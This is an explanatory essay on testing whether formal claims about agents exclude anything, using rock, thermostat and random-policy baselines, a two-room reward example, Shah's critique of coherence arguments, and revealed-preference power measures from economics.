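# Tests for whether a formal claim about agents has content

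## What it means for a formal claim about agents to have content

A formal claim about agents is a mathematical statement about systems that take in information and act on it. Economists prove such claims about consumers, control theorists about regulators, and computer scientists about learning programs. Typical results are that an agent with consistent preferences maximizes something, or that a system able to reach many goals must contain a model of its surroundings. People then use these results to argue about real animals, firms and AI systems. Those arguments work only if the claim rules something out, because a claim that is true of every system gives no information about any of them.

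One formal claim about agents is that, for any system that makes decisions, there is a reward function that its behavior maximizes. A reward function assigns a number to each step, and the system's score is the sum of those numbers over time. If the reward is zero at every step, every way of behaving scores zero, so whatever the system does is optimal. The claim is therefore true of a chess champion, a coin, and, if lying still counts as a decision, a rock. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, trace this observation to work by Stuart Russell in 1998 and by Andrew Ng and Russell in 2000 on inverse reinforcement learning, the problem of working out from behavior which reward an agent pursues. The zero reward function is always a possible solution to that problem, as The Gradient's *Learning from humans* explains, so researchers need some further principle to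 rule it out.

### Content as what a claim rules out

In *The Logic of Scientific Discovery* (1959), the philosopher Karl Popper made the link between informing and forbidding exact. He defined a statement's empirical content as the class of its potential falsifiers, the possible observation reports that would contradict it. A tautology has no potential falsifiers, a self-contradiction conflicts with every report, and useful scientific statements lie in between. One statement has more content than another if its potential falsifiers include all of the other's and some more. For example, "all orbits of heavenly bodies are circles" has more content than "all orbits of planets are circles", because a planet with a noncircular orbit would refute both, while a comet with one would refute only the first. Some pairs can't be ranked this way. "All orbits of planets are circles" and "all orbits of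 heavenly bodies are ellipses" each forbid something that the other permits.

The same idea applies to agents, with systems in place of observation reports. Relative to a class of systems, a claim's content is the set of members for which it is false, and the claim is empty if there are none. *The Model Theory of Falsification* (Dale, 2022) makes falsifiability relative in the same way. A hypothesis is falsifiable against a background class if some finite set of observations is possible in the background but impossible under the hypothesis. The framework of Newtonian mechanics, in which acceleration is some function of position, velocity and time, is unfalsifiable in this sense because some Newtonian system can fit any finite data on moving particles that a smooth motion can fit. The added hypothesis that no force acts on the particle does have content, since two observations then fix a straight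 line and any later one may refute the hypothesis.

Like that example, many claims about agents contain a function that can be chosen freely, as in "there is some utility function such that...". Popper reports a similar warning from the physicist Philipp Frank, that very general laws such as the conservation of energy tend to become tautological unless a few measurements are enough to fix the state of the system.

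A formal claim about agents can exclude some systems and still be of little help to someone observing an agent, because it may not exclude any observations. Economists who represent preferences by numbers rely on an axiom called separability, which requires, roughly, a countable set of options dense enough to fall between any two that differ in rank. A ranking of the points of a plane by their first coordinate, with the second used only to break ties, violates this axiom. Yet Dale proves that adding the axiom to any first-order theory of preference makes no difference that could be detected in a finite record. By contrast, a single observed cycle refutes the rule that preferences never form a cycle. *Choice and Market Design* (2021) adds a practical distinction between theories of choice that some pattern of choices would contradict and theories for which an effective procedure can find the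 contradiction in given data.

A theorem is true in every possible case, so it has no potential falsifiers, and by that measure even the deepest theorem has as little content as "a rock is a rock". But theorems differ in what they let someone infer from a fact about a real system. "Every whole number divisible by four is even" and "every whole number divisible by four equals itself" are both necessary truths. Someone who learns that bricks come in packs of four can use the first to conclude that any delivery splits into two equal piles, or, after counting an odd number of bricks, that a pack was short. The second permits neither inference. So in a theorem of the form "if a system is A, then it is B", the properties A and B can have content even though the theorem that links them has none, and the theorem's usefulness depends on what those properties exclude.

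### Three ways to be empty

*Everything is B.* The premise is then unnecessary, and the check is to drop it and see whether the conclusion still follows. The zero-reward claim fails this check, since its proof never used the fact that the system makes decisions. The claim that a consistent agent maximizes a utility function also fails, at least on the reading, described in AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?*, that such arguments exclude no behavior. The fault is common when language models translate mathematics into Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. *Lean-GAP* (2026), a data set of graduate algebra problems, reports 155 machine-written statements that assert only that something exists, with no condition on what, and another 105 whose conclusion is just "True". These statements contain no error that the proof checker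 would detect.

A theorem can still be valuable, though, when one of its premises is trivially true. A critic of the Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis noticed that one condition was true by construction and concluded that the theorem was void. An audit, *Does a Trivially True Predicate Invalidate a Kernel-Checked Proof?* (2026), confirmed that the condition was always true but rejected the conclusion, because such a premise is easy to prove and the full result remains. The Riemann hypothesis is valuable without any premise. But a claim about agents is usually meant to tell us something about agents in particular, and a conclusion that holds without the premise may be equally true of things that aren't agents, such as rocks.

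A claim of the form "if A then B" has no content if nothing satisfies A. Logic counts the claim as true whenever A is false, so contradictory premises prove anything. Exhibiting one system that meets all the premises together rules this out. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) describes a competition problem about infinite periodic words whose Lean translation mistranslated the requirement that the period be minimal. The premises required a word that does not match itself when shifted by zero places, which is impossible, and a language model derived the contradiction and used it to finish the proof. In computer-checked geometry, *The Lebrun–Salamon conjecture is true in dimension up to 56* (2026) prioritizes constructing examples over removing more of the assumptions it borrows from the literature, because examples would show that its definitions describe something.

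*B merely restates A.* One can check for this by replacing each defined term with its definition and seeing whether anything is left to prove. *Sage* (2026), also on translation into Lean, calls one version the triviality trap, in which a prover asked to characterize the objects with property P answers "the set of objects with property P", and the proof takes one line. The restatement can be harder to spot in claims about agents. For example, "goal-directed" in the premise may already mean "acts as if it maximized a score", and the conclusion then says that such a score exists. Whether B merely restates A is a matter of degree, since premises in some sense contain everything that follows from them, and theorems differ in how much work it takes to derive the conclusion.

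Formal verification, the use of computers to prove that designs and programs behave as intended, includes automated checks of this kind. A model checker explores the possible runs of a design and tests whether a specification holds in all of them. The specification "every request eventually gets a reply" holds for a design that never makes a request. Beer and colleagues devised a method that detects such vacuous successes and, for genuine ones, produces "interesting witnesses", which are runs that satisfy the specification non-vacuously, such as one in which a request is made and gets a reply. *Vacuity detection in temporal model checking* explains that even a success can be suspect because the model of the system or the specification may contain an error.

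Mei and Douglas (2026), in *Beyond LLM Judge*, test whether a Lean theorem can be proved by unfolding definitions and routine simplification alone. They also replace the conclusion with a meaningless placeholder and run the proof again. If the proof still succeeds, it never depended on the conclusion, most likely because the premises contradict each other. They added the check after a language model judged a statement about the zeros of the Fresnel integrals faithful to its source, although two of its hypotheses were incompatible. However, Ben-David, Copty and colleagues note in *Vacuity in practice* that engineers do not regard all the vacuities they find as problems. For example, a designer may want a rule for an emergency that never arises.

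### Five tests

Those checks apply to the text of a claim. For claims about agents, it is often more useful to pick a system that nobody would call an agent and see whether the claim is true of it. Below, a claim passes a test if it is false of the test system, and fails otherwise.

The rock test checks whether a claim about agents also holds for an inert object, such as a rock. If it does, the claim does not capture what distinguishes agents from things that do nothing. If it doesn't, the claim excludes at least one system and so is not empty. The result can depend on how the claim is worded. Abel, Barreto and colleagues observe that one can view a rock as having the goal of rolling down a hill. *Agents and Devices* (2018) points out that "wanting to reach the ground" does not explain the parabola of a falling stone, which Newtonian physics predicts more easily, so a definition that favors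 the simpler description excludes the stone. For claims about regulators, the natural inert object to use is a doorstop.

The lookup-table test uses a system that only reads stored answers from a table. If a claim fails the test, it concerns outward behavior and doesn't support conclusions about internal planning or reasoning. A claim that passes constrains how the system produces its behavior or what resources it needs. The closest real example in *Agents and Devices* is AlphaGo's policy network, which plays Go at a high level by only reacting, without searching ahead. Even so, "it wants to win" is by far the shortest description of it.

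The random-policy test checks whether, or how often, the claim holds for a system that acts at random. Seeing an agent satisfy the claim is weak evidence of anything if random behavior satisfies it nine times in ten, but it suggests a cause other than chance if random behavior almost never does.

A claim about agents passes the thermostat test if it draws the line somewhere above simple feedback, so that a thermostat does not count as an agent. A claim that fails may still exclude a great deal, but it does not separate feedback from whatever more "agent" should mean. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) uses the thermostat against purely behavioral definitions of agency, which count it as an agent although most people would not. *Agents and Devices* treats the thermostat as a borderline case, because "if it is too cold,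 start heating" and "keep the temperature near the setting" are about equally simple descriptions of what it does.

The relabeling test checks whether renaming or regrouping a system's states can make a conclusion true of any system, or reverse it. If it can, the conclusion reflects the choice of description. Otherwise, it is more plausibly a fact about the system. Abel, Barreto and colleagues argue that four standard marks of agency (a boundary, being the source of one's actions, having a goal, adapting) all depend on such choices. Their argument is philosophical, without a formal proof, and it still allows claims about agents to have content, because a claim can rule out many possibilities once the description is fixed.

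If a rock satisfies a claim, the claim may exclude nothing. But a claim can hold for rocks and still exclude something, as "this system never moves by itself" excludes dogs. To show that a claim is empty, one has to show that every system in the class satisfies it, as the zero-reward argument does. If a thermostat satisfies a claim, the claim may exclude too little for its intended use, which is a milder fault. "The room returns to 20 degrees after a disturbance" rules out rocks and most random devices, which is enough for a heating engineer but not for someone arguing that a system would resist being switched off.

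### A world with two rooms

In a very small world, we can list every case. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) uses worlds with two states and two actions. Suppose the states are two rooms, Left and Right. The system may start in either room, and at each step it either stays or switches.

A policy is a rule that gives the system's action, or the probability of each action, for each situation or history. There are four deterministic policies that depend only on the current room.

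| Policy | In Left | In Right | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always stay | stay | stay | never leaves its first room |
| Always switch | switch | switch | alternates forever |
| Go left | stay | switch | settles in Left |
| Go right | switch | stay | settles in Right |

In this world, a system that follows "always stay" behaves like a rock. One that follows "go left" behaves like a thermostat, since it returns to Left whenever something moves it. Each row is a lookup table with two entries. A system that tosses a coin at every step follows a random policy.

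A history is the full sequence of rooms and actions up to a given time, such as Left, switch, Right, stay, Right. A utility function assigns numbers to outcomes, which may be rooms or whole histories. A reward function assigns numbers to single steps, so here it consists of four numbers, one for each action in each room. The score is the sum of the rewards from each step, usually with less weight on later steps.

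A utility function on histories can express some preferences that a reward function on steps cannot. Suppose someone wants the system to switch states exactly once in two steps, wherever it starts. A utility function can assign 1 to histories with one switch and 0 to all others. For a reward function, the problem arises when the system is in Right after the first step. It should now stay if it began in Left, but switch if it began in Right, so staying in Right would have to earn both more and less than switching. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) also treats preferences over sequences of states and actions in two-state worlds.

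With the same four numbers, a stronger claim has more content. "Some reward function makes this policy optimal" excludes nothing. "Some reward function makes this policy the only optimal one" still admits all four deterministic policies, because the reward can be 1 for the policy's own action in each room and 0 for the other. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, call the question "rather trivial" in this form. But the stronger claim excludes the coin-tosser, because mixing two actions is optimal only if each action is optimal alone.

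The four policies form 15 non-empty sets, but only nine of these can be exactly the set of optimal policies for some reward function. Under Skalse and Abate's criterion, a reward function can only make stay, switch or both optimal in each room, which gives three options per room and nine sets in total. One of the six excluded sets is the pair "go left" and "go right", which represents the task of using each action in exactly one room. Abel, Dabney and colleagues show that any reward function that makes both of these policies optimal also makes the other two optimal. The count of nine assumes that the system can start in either room. If it always starts in Left, "always stay" and "go left" behave identically, so no reward function can separate them.

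Relabeling the actions "go to Left" and "go to Right" instead of "stay" and "switch" leaves every movement unchanged. "Always stay" and "always switch" each took the same action in both rooms, but under the new labels their actions depend on the room. "Go left" and "go right" used to take different actions in different rooms, and now each takes the same action in both. The claim "this system's action depends on where it is" therefore changes truth value for all four policies.

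## The claim that every agent maximizes a utility function

Economists and AI researchers often describe a rational agent as a maximizer of expected utility. Such an agent gives every outcome a number, weights the numbers by how probable each action makes the outcomes, and takes the action with the highest average. The standard support for this description is a theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s. It concerns preferences between lotteries, where a lottery is a set of outcomes with a probability for each, and it has four axioms:

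- Completeness: of any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or is indifferent.
- Transitivity: an agent that prefers X to Y and Y to Z also prefers X to Z.
- Independence: mixing two lotteries with the same third one, in the same proportion, does not change which the agent prefers.
- Continuity: no outcome is so good or so bad that even the tiniest chance of it outweighs everything else.

An agent that satisfies all four chooses as if it maximized the expectation of some utility function.

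According to coherence arguments, an agent that violates the axioms follows a dominated strategy, meaning that some other strategy never does worse and is certain to do better in at least one situation. A very capable agent would notice and avoid any such waste that people could notice, so it should look to them like an expected utility maximizer. Rohin Shah (2018) replies in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* that this conclusion is empty, because every possible way of behaving maximizes the expectation of some utility function.

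### Shah's construction and its correction

Shah starts from a system's whole policy, so that for every history h we know which action the system would take next. He then defines a utility function U on pairs of a history and an action:

U(h, a) = 1 if the policy would take action a after history h, and 0 otherwise.

The system gets a U of 1 at every time step, because it always does what its policy prescribes. A system that ever does anything else gets 0 at that step, so its total over all time steps is lower. The original policy therefore maximizes total U. This holds for any deterministic policy, because the argument doesn't depend on what the policy prescribes.

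Requiring a real goal to favor some behaviors over others rules out the zero reward function but not U, because U ranks the system's own policy above the alternatives.

As stated, though, the construction has a gap. A commenter who had co-written an earlier paper with a similar construction pointed out that the utility has to stay at 0 forever once the system deviates from its policy. Otherwise the system can get more total utility by deviating, if that makes the run longer. Suppose a robot can run for at most ten steps, and its policy is to switch itself off at the first step and, if it is somehow still running, to sit still. If it follows the policy, it gets 1 and the run ends. If it doesn't switch off, it gets 0 at the first step and then 1 for each of nine steps of sitting still, for a total of 9. Staying on therefore has higher utility under U, and the robot's actual policy isn't optimal.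 The corrected function gives 1 at a step only if the policy could have produced the entire history so far. Staying on then gives a total of 0, while switching off still gives 1. Shah replied that he had been assuming endless runs, where either version works (with later steps counting for less, so that the sums stay finite).

Penalties solve the same problem more simply. If the prescribed action earns 0 and any other action earns −1, a system that always takes the prescribed action totals 0, which is the highest possible total however long the run. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, use this approach for Markov decision processes, the standard model of step-by-step choice, in which the next state depends only on the current state and action. They credit Leike and colleagues with the result for rewards that depend on the history, and prove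 a counterpart for rewards on single steps. For any policy that depends only on the current state, let the reward be 0 for actions the policy sometimes takes in that state and −1 for actions it never takes. The policy scores 0, which is the maximum. If it is deterministic, every departure from it is penalized, so it is the only optimal policy.

The proof gives a weaker result for a policy that randomizes. The coin-tosser in the two-room world sometimes takes each action in each room, so the construction penalizes no action and yields only the zero reward function.

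### How the claim does on the tests

Shah's examples include a robot that constantly twitches, an agent that always picks the action whose name starts with "A", and an agent with a randomly generated action for every history. None of them seems to have a goal, yet each maximizes a utility function by the construction above. In the comments, Shah adopted the example of a random number generator wired to a robot's motors. If that robot breaks down and stops twitching, one can say it was maximizing a function that assigned utility 1 to breaking at exactly that moment. Another reader calls this the Texas Sharpshooter utility function, after the marksman who shoots at a barn and then paints a target around the hole.

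The claim therefore fails the rock test, since a rock that does nothing after every history maximizes a utility function that rewards doing nothing. It fails the lookup-table test because U is the table, with a 1 next to each stored answer and a 0 next to every other answer. It fails the random-policy test because every randomly generated policy satisfies it. Thermostats satisfy it too. One might try to exclude rocks and thermostats by defining a preference as what the system would choose between two histories if it had plenty of time to think. Shah answers that if a rock can't "choose" in this sense, someone has to explain what choosing means for an AI system in a way that doesn't also cover rocks.

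The twitching robot also shows how little the claim predicts. One reader objected that a robot trying to twitch as much as possible might protect its power supply, since a broken robot can't twitch. That is true of a robot that plans to maximize its lifetime total of twitches. A robot with random numbers feeding its motors wouldn't, although the two might look alike until something threatened the power supply. Someone who knows only that a robot maximizes some utility function can't tell whether it will protect its power supply. Knowing that the robot is intelligent isn't enough either, according to Shah, because a system could contain an excellent model of the world that has no influence on its actions.

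In *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, Ronny Fernandez restates the argument in two premises: all behavior maximizes some utility function, and not all behavior is goal-directed. It follows that maximizing some utility function does not make a system goal-directed. Fernandez calls the argument technically sound but thinks it misses an important connection between coherence and goals.

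The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem still has content. Suppose someone prefers an apple to a banana, but prefers a coin flip between a banana and a cherry to a coin flip between an apple and a cherry. These preferences violate independence, and no utility function on the three fruits can represent them. The theorem also allows a compact description of agents that satisfy the axioms. Ten outcomes form 45 pairs and infinitely many lotteries, yet ten numbers determine every choice such an agent makes. Shah's argument removes the parts of the setting that give the theorem this content. In a world without chance, most of the axioms have nothing to apply to, and what remains is mainly transitivity. If the outcomes are whole histories, transitivity doesn't constrain what an observer sees either, because the system produces only one history and, as AI Impacts notes, could have a utility function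 that rates that history above all others.

### States, steps and histories

The content of the claim depends on what inputs the utility function may take. In the two-room world, we can count the behaviors that each choice of inputs excludes. In the first three steps of a run that continues forever, a system may face 14 different situations: two possible starting rooms, four histories after one step and eight after two. With two actions available in each situation, there are 2^14, or 16,384, ways to behave.

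| Numbers assigned to | Ways to behave that can be the only optimal one |
|---|---|
| Whole histories with actions | 16,384 |
| The current room and the action | 4 |
| The room entered | 2 |

A utility function on histories excludes none of the 16,384 policies. If the reward depends only on the current room and the action, only the four policies from the earlier table remain, because a uniquely optimal policy can depend only on the current room. If the reward depends only on which room the system enters, two policies remain. "Go left" is the only optimal policy when Left has the higher reward, and "go right" is the only one when Right does. "Always stay" and "always switch" are optimal only if the rooms have equal rewards, in which case every policy is optimal.

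*A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* proves a general result of this kind for worlds without chance, where only the final state has value. If all final states are equally valuable, every policy is optimal, so the theorem sets that case aside. It then rules out exactly the policies whose choices, chained together, imply that all final states are equally valuable. "Always stay" is one such policy. It chooses Left over Right when in Left, and Right over Left when in Right, so both rooms must have the same value.

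How much this excludes depends on the size of the world and on the wording. Suppose there are ten rooms, each one step from all the others, and the reward depends only on the room entered. A policy is a list of ten destinations, so there are ten billion policies. If a policy never enters some room, it is optimal for a reward that is lower for that room and equal for all the others. So if the rewards can't all be equal, the claim excludes only the 3,628,800 policies with ten different destinations. These are about 0.04 percent of the total, so a policy drawn at random would almost always satisfy the claim. If the policy must also be the only optimal one, ten policies remain, each of which always goes to one particular room. A random policy would satisfy that claim about once in a billion draws. Economists have turned similar comparisons into statistical tests of rational choice.

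Skalse and colleagues use the two-room world to ask which rankings of all four policies, from worst to best, a reward can produce. Of the 24 rankings without ties, rewards on rooms and actions can produce only 12. For example, no such reward ranks both "always stay" and "always switch" above both "go left" and "go right". So although these rewards can make any deterministic policy optimal, the claim that one of them represents the system's complete preferences between policies excludes half of the rankings without ties.

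However, a reward that depends only on the current room can't represent some goals. Suppose a night watchman walks back and forth between two rooms, following the policy "always switch". Under such a reward, this policy can be optimal only for someone indifferent between the rooms, but the employer is paying for the walking. We can represent the employer's goal by splitting each room into two states, "just arrived from the other room" and "was already here", and rewarding arrivals. The watchman then maximizes reward. This is an example of the relabeling test, since regrouping the states allows a policy that was previously excluded. If we keep splitting until every history is its own state, we return to Shah's construction.

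Philosophers call splitting one alternative into several "fine individuation" and worry that it trivializes the axioms of preference. Someone who chooses X over Y on Monday, Y over Z on Tuesday and Z over X on Wednesday seems to have circular preferences. But if the day matters, Monday's Y and Tuesday's Y are different alternatives, and the preferences aren't circular. An observer can ask a person whether the day mattered, but with a system that can't answer, the observer has to decide which differences count.

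Richard Ngo discussed the same choice between preferences over states and preferences over trajectories in a 2019 reply to Shah. He concluded that Shah was broadly correct, but that the issue was more complex than Shah had presented it. Shah acknowledges that the theorem is more interesting when utility functions are defined on snapshots of the world, but adds that such functions can't capture everything people care about and that an AI system wouldn't necessarily have one.

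### Goals about outcomes

Several defenders of coherence arguments accept the construction but deny that it affects their claim. In their view, the arguments were always about agents that care how the world turns out, and a utility function that gives credit for the action itself is the wrong kind. One reviewer reads Eliezer Yudkowsky, the writer on AI risk whose version of the argument prompted Shah's essay, as claiming that if an agent is goal-directed, then it must maximize expected utility. The goal can concern a single final moment, several future moments, or a whole stretch of time. The argument weakens only when the agent cares more about its immediate actions than about their consequences.

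If the claim is read as a conditional about goal-directed systems, it excludes some systems, but only through its premise. Twitching robots and rocks aren't counterexamples, because they aren't goal-directed. Nobody can therefore use the conditional to show that a given system is goal-directed.

Money pumps, the usual illustration of why violating the axioms is bad, rely on the same premise. Suppose someone strictly prefers apples to bananas, bananas to cherries and cherries to apples, and will pay a penny for each swap for a fruit they prefer. After three swaps with a trader, this person has the original fruit back and is three cents poorer. This is obviously a loss only if the person wants money and does not enjoy trading for its own sake. When a commenter suggested that coherence should at least rule out giving away limitless dollars for nothing, Shah replied that the giver might value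 the recipient's happiness.

Shah objects that the conclusion excludes nothing, whereas Elliott Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, objects that the theorem gives no reason to accept its premises. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem shows that preferences satisfying the axioms have a utility representation, but it is not about dominated strategies or exploitation. Money-pump arguments are a separate attempt to defend the axioms, by showing that an agent that violates one can be led into trades that leave it worse off in some respect it cares about. A critic in the comments finds Thornley's title absurd, since there plainly are theorems relevant to coherence, and compares it to denying that there are impossibility theorems about voting because one disputes their assumptions. That is a fair complaint about the title, but it does not show that the theorem itself links violating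 the axioms to exploitation.

### Behavior under other circumstances

Another reply is that the construction works less well once we specify a system's full counterfactual behavior, including what it would do if its actions had different effects. A policy covers every possible history, but only in one environment, where each action has fixed effects.

Suppose the two-room system has one button for staying and one for switching, and someone may swap the wires. If the system can tell which wiring is in place, it has four possible policies under each, or 16 combinations. Only two of these can be uniquely optimal for a single reward on the room entered, which are going left under both wirings and going right under both. A system that ignores the wiring follows neither, because if it settled in Left before the swap, pressing the same buttons afterward makes it settle in Right. The claim now excludes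 14 of 16 combinations, whereas under one wiring it excluded two of four policies.

Shah conceded in the discussion that counterfactual behavior gives expected utility maximization some content. But it does so only if the utility function's domain is restricted. If the function can depend on the wiring and the button presses, it can again fit all 16 combinations.

In practice the restriction is often easy to supply. The defender who raised the point gave the example of an *E. coli* bacterium swimming in search of food. Food and energy are obvious candidates for the resources it must use efficiently, and once we name them, a coherence theorem makes predictions about its swimming that could be false. Shah agreed about particular systems like this one, but objected to the abstract argument that intelligent systems are goal-directed, which doesn't name any resource or outcome.

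### Selection by training

In a comment on Shah's essay, Yudkowsky says the essay misses how the argument works. Reinforcement learning changes a program's behavior according to its score, and almost any training environment scores outcomes that come after the action. A program that trades apples for cherries, cherries for bananas, and bananas for apples ends up with fewer pennies and a lower score, so training removes the habit. Natural selection does the same to organisms, which is why animals mostly act as if they had ranked desires. A preference for histories full of circular trades is logically possible, but on this view training would remove it.

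One reply is that this argument has two parts. The first is that outcomes are what matter to the agent, for some reason still to be supplied. The second is that if they are, certain behavior follows. Training a system on later results is a good reason to accept the first part, but it is a fact about how people build the system, not part of any coherence theorem. A system could be extremely good at satisfying a desire to avoid all planning and act at random, and nothing in its own preferences would count against that. If we instead define "better" as better by a measure of future outcomes, we can derive goal-directedness, but the conclusion then largely restates the definition.

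The replier's example is a class of teenagers playing a pretend stock market. They don't care about finishing with lots of money and just want the displayed prices to match their favorite funny numbers, such as 666. The market would be full of easy profits that no one takes. A third commenter objected that these students would soon run out of money, leaving the trading to players who follow coherent procedures, and that random differences between players would be enough to start this process. In the original example, though, no one is trying to make money. The objection works if some players happen to trade profitably and the rules make continuing to play depend on having money. In that case, the rules select for an outcome, as Yudkowsky's training environment does.

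The disagreement is partly about what to call a coherence argument. Yudkowsky's side includes the argument from training, while his critics mean only the step from caring about outcomes to maximizing utility. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, distinguishes three reasons for expecting AI systems to care strongly about consequences, which he calls the external competition, internal competition and training arguments. He considers all three directionally valid. These arguments have content because they predict what a process will produce, and it might produce something else.

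Katja Grace's *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (2021) also argues against Shah, but it claims a tendency, whereas he had denied a logical implication. If every system already maximizes some utility function, no pressure can make a system do so more. One response to the essay similarly argues that any agent is a maximizer in the purely behavioral sense, so a stronger argument that AI systems will become maximizers isn't the main thing missing. The claim has content only if the tendency is toward something narrower, such as maximizing a function of outcomes.

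The strength of that pressure is an empirical question. In *How Bad Is Incoherence?*, Arkes, Gigerenzer and Hertwig find little evidence that violations of coherence do people much harm, or that people would fail to learn to avoid the harmful ones. They also argue that rules of behavior that serve people well can imply incoherence. The point about learning fits Yudkowsky's account, since experience would remove the harmful violations. But it gives no reason to expect learning to remove violations that do little harm, so a trained system could keep any circular preferences that its training never penalized.

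## The claim that choices are rational, compared with random choices

Any behavior maximizes some utility function if the function may depend on the whole history. Economists who study consumers avoid this by assigning utility only to bundles of goods and requiring a single function to explain every recorded purchase. They also assume that the consumer always wants more of something, because otherwise a constant function, like the zero reward, would make every purchase optimal. With these restrictions, the claim that a consumer maximizes utility can be false, and the random-policy test can measure how demanding the claim is.

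### Purchases that contradict each other

The data for such a test are the prices and the bundle bought on each of a shopper's trips. If the shopper buys bundle A when a different bundle B costs no more, economists say that A is directly revealed preferred to B. The weak axiom of revealed preference forbids B from also being directly revealed preferred to A on another trip. The generalized axiom (GARP) also covers chains of choices. If the shopper buys A when B is affordable, and on another trip buys B when C is affordable, then the shopper must never buy C when A costs less. Buying C when A costs the same is allowed, because the shopper may be indifferent between them.

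Afriat's theorem, from 1967, connects this check to utility. In the version that Crawford and De Rock (2013), in *Empirical Revealed Preference*, present, a finite record satisfies GARP exactly when some utility function explains all the purchases. To find such a function, one looks for a utility level U and a positive weight λ for each trip, such that for every pair of trips s and t:

U(t) − U(s) ≤ λ(s) × (cost of bundle t at the prices of trip s − cost of bundle s at those prices)

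The weight converts money into utility. The inequality means that the utility of bundle t can exceed that of bundle s by at most the weight times the extra cost of bundle t on trip s. A computer can quickly check whether suitable numbers exist.

The theorem also shows that there is no separate way to test the common assumption that utility is concave, which means roughly that additional units matter less and less. If some utility function explains the purchases, a concave one does too, so no finite record of this kind can refute concavity without also ruling out every utility function.

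Some records can't refute utility maximization. If everything a shopper could afford last year is also affordable this year, with money to spare, the two budget lines never cross and no pair of purchases can violate GARP. *The Power of Revealed Preference Tests* (Andreoni, Gillen and Harbaugh, 2013) points out that yearly data often come close to this, because incomes grow while relative prices stay fairly stable. Missing data can have the same effect. Varian showed in 1988 that if all the prices or all the quantities of one good are missing, they can always be filled in so that the record passes.

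### How often a random shopper fails

Suppose a shopper spends 3 dollars on each of two trips. On the first trip apples cost 1 dollar and pears cost 2, and on the second trip the prices are swapped. With x apples and y pears, the budget lines are x + 2y = 3 and 2x + y = 3, which cross at one apple and one pear. (The shopper can buy fractions of a fruit.)

On the first line, the number of apples, x, runs from 0 to 3. The bundles with at most one apple make up a third of the line, and the shopper could also have afforded them on the second trip. A third of the second line was likewise affordable on the first trip. The shopper violates the weak axiom if both choices fall in these thirds, which happens when she buys mostly the more expensive fruit on each trip. A shopper who picks a point uniformly along each line does this with probability 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/9, so about 89 percent of random shoppers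 pass the test.

*The Power of Nonparametric Tests of Preference Maximization* (Bronars 1987) introduced this comparison. The power of a test is the probability that a random chooser fails it, which is 11 percent here. For larger sets of budgets, researchers usually estimate power by simulating thousands of random choosers. More budgets usually give more power. If the shopper faced ten such pairs of trips, each with different fruits, and we checked each pair separately, only about 31 percent of random shoppers would pass all ten.

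### Subtracting the random pass rate

Reinhard Selten's measure of predictive success is r − a, where r is the share of subjects who pass and a is the "area", the share of possible behavior that the theory allows. For GARP, researchers usually take a to be the pass rate of Bronars's random choosers. If 95 percent of subjects pass the test with the two fruits, the measure is 0.95 − 0.89, or about 0.06, and it would be only 0.11 if everyone passed.

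Beatty and Crawford (2011), in *How Demanding Is the Revealed Preference Approach to Demand?*, applied Selten's measure to tests of consumer behavior. They asked whether a high pass rate supported economic theory or showed that almost any behavior would pass. In an earlier version of the paper, they used the measure on a large, nationally representative panel of Spanish consumers and concluded that it can radically change how well economic theories appear to perform.

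Demuynck (2015), in *Statistical inference for measures of predictive success*, gives figures for 671 Spanish households' purchases in 14 categories over eight quarters. Selten's measure for GARP was 0.012, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −0.008 to 0.033. The published scores imply that about 92 percent of the households passed, as did about 91 percent of random choices, so the households' high pass rate is hardly any evidence that they maximize utility. A more specific theory, in which tobacco use builds up a habit that wears off over time, scored 0.15, with a confidence interval that excluded zero.

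The two rates can also be combined by division instead of subtraction. Demuynck computes the ratio r/a as well, and it gave the highest score to a theory of lifetime planning that only one of the 671 households satisfied. Random households satisfied it even less often, so the ratio was 6.7. *Distilling Models of Bounded-Rational Choice* (2026) includes a general warning that the ratio can favor theories that explain few people, as long as they are also unlikely to explain random choices. Selten defended subtraction with axioms. One requires a theory that allows everything to score the same as a theory that allows nothing. Another, which is more open to dispute, requires comparisons between theories to depend only on the differences in their pass rates and in their areas.

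*Theory as Data Compression* (Cueva, 2026) drops the second axiom and tests whether a theory makes the data shorter to describe. Its score is r − log N / log I, where r is the pass rate, I is the number of possible outcomes and N is slightly more than the number that the theory allows. If we divide each of the two budget lines into 30 equal segments, there are 900 pairs of choices, and the weak axiom allows 800 of them. With a 95 percent pass rate, the score is about −0.03. Narrowing 900 possibilities to 800 shortens the description by almost nothing, and describing the 5 percent of exceptions lengthens it by more. Cueva found the same pattern in data from a prisoner's dilemma experiment, where the best theory that only listed allowed outcomes had a positive Selten score but a negative compression score.

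A perfect pass rate means little when random choices pass almost as often. *Revealed Preference Analysis Under Limited Attention* (2022) tested a theory in which people may overlook some of their options. Every subject was consistent with the basic version of the theory, but so were 96 percent of simulated subjects who chose uniformly at random. Selten's measure, the difference between the two pass rates, was therefore 0.04. When the simulated subjects instead drew at random from choices that real subjects had made, 88 percent passed, and the measure rose to 0.12.

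### Which random chooser

That difference is a general problem because there are many ways to choose at random. Three random shoppers with the two fruit budgets give very different results.

| What the shopper draws at random | Random shoppers who fail | Selten's measure if 95% of subjects pass |
|---|---|---|
| The share of the fruit that is apples, from 0 to 1 | 25% | 0.20 |
| The share of the money spent on apples, from 0 to 1 | 11% | 0.06 |
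| The share of the money spent on apples, from 1/4 to 3/4 | 3% | −0.02 |

The first two shoppers both choose uniformly from the full range of possibilities, and differ only in whether the choice is uniform in the number of fruit or in money. Comparing them applies the relabeling test to the baseline. Switching between these two descriptions of the same bundles changes the power by more than a factor of two.

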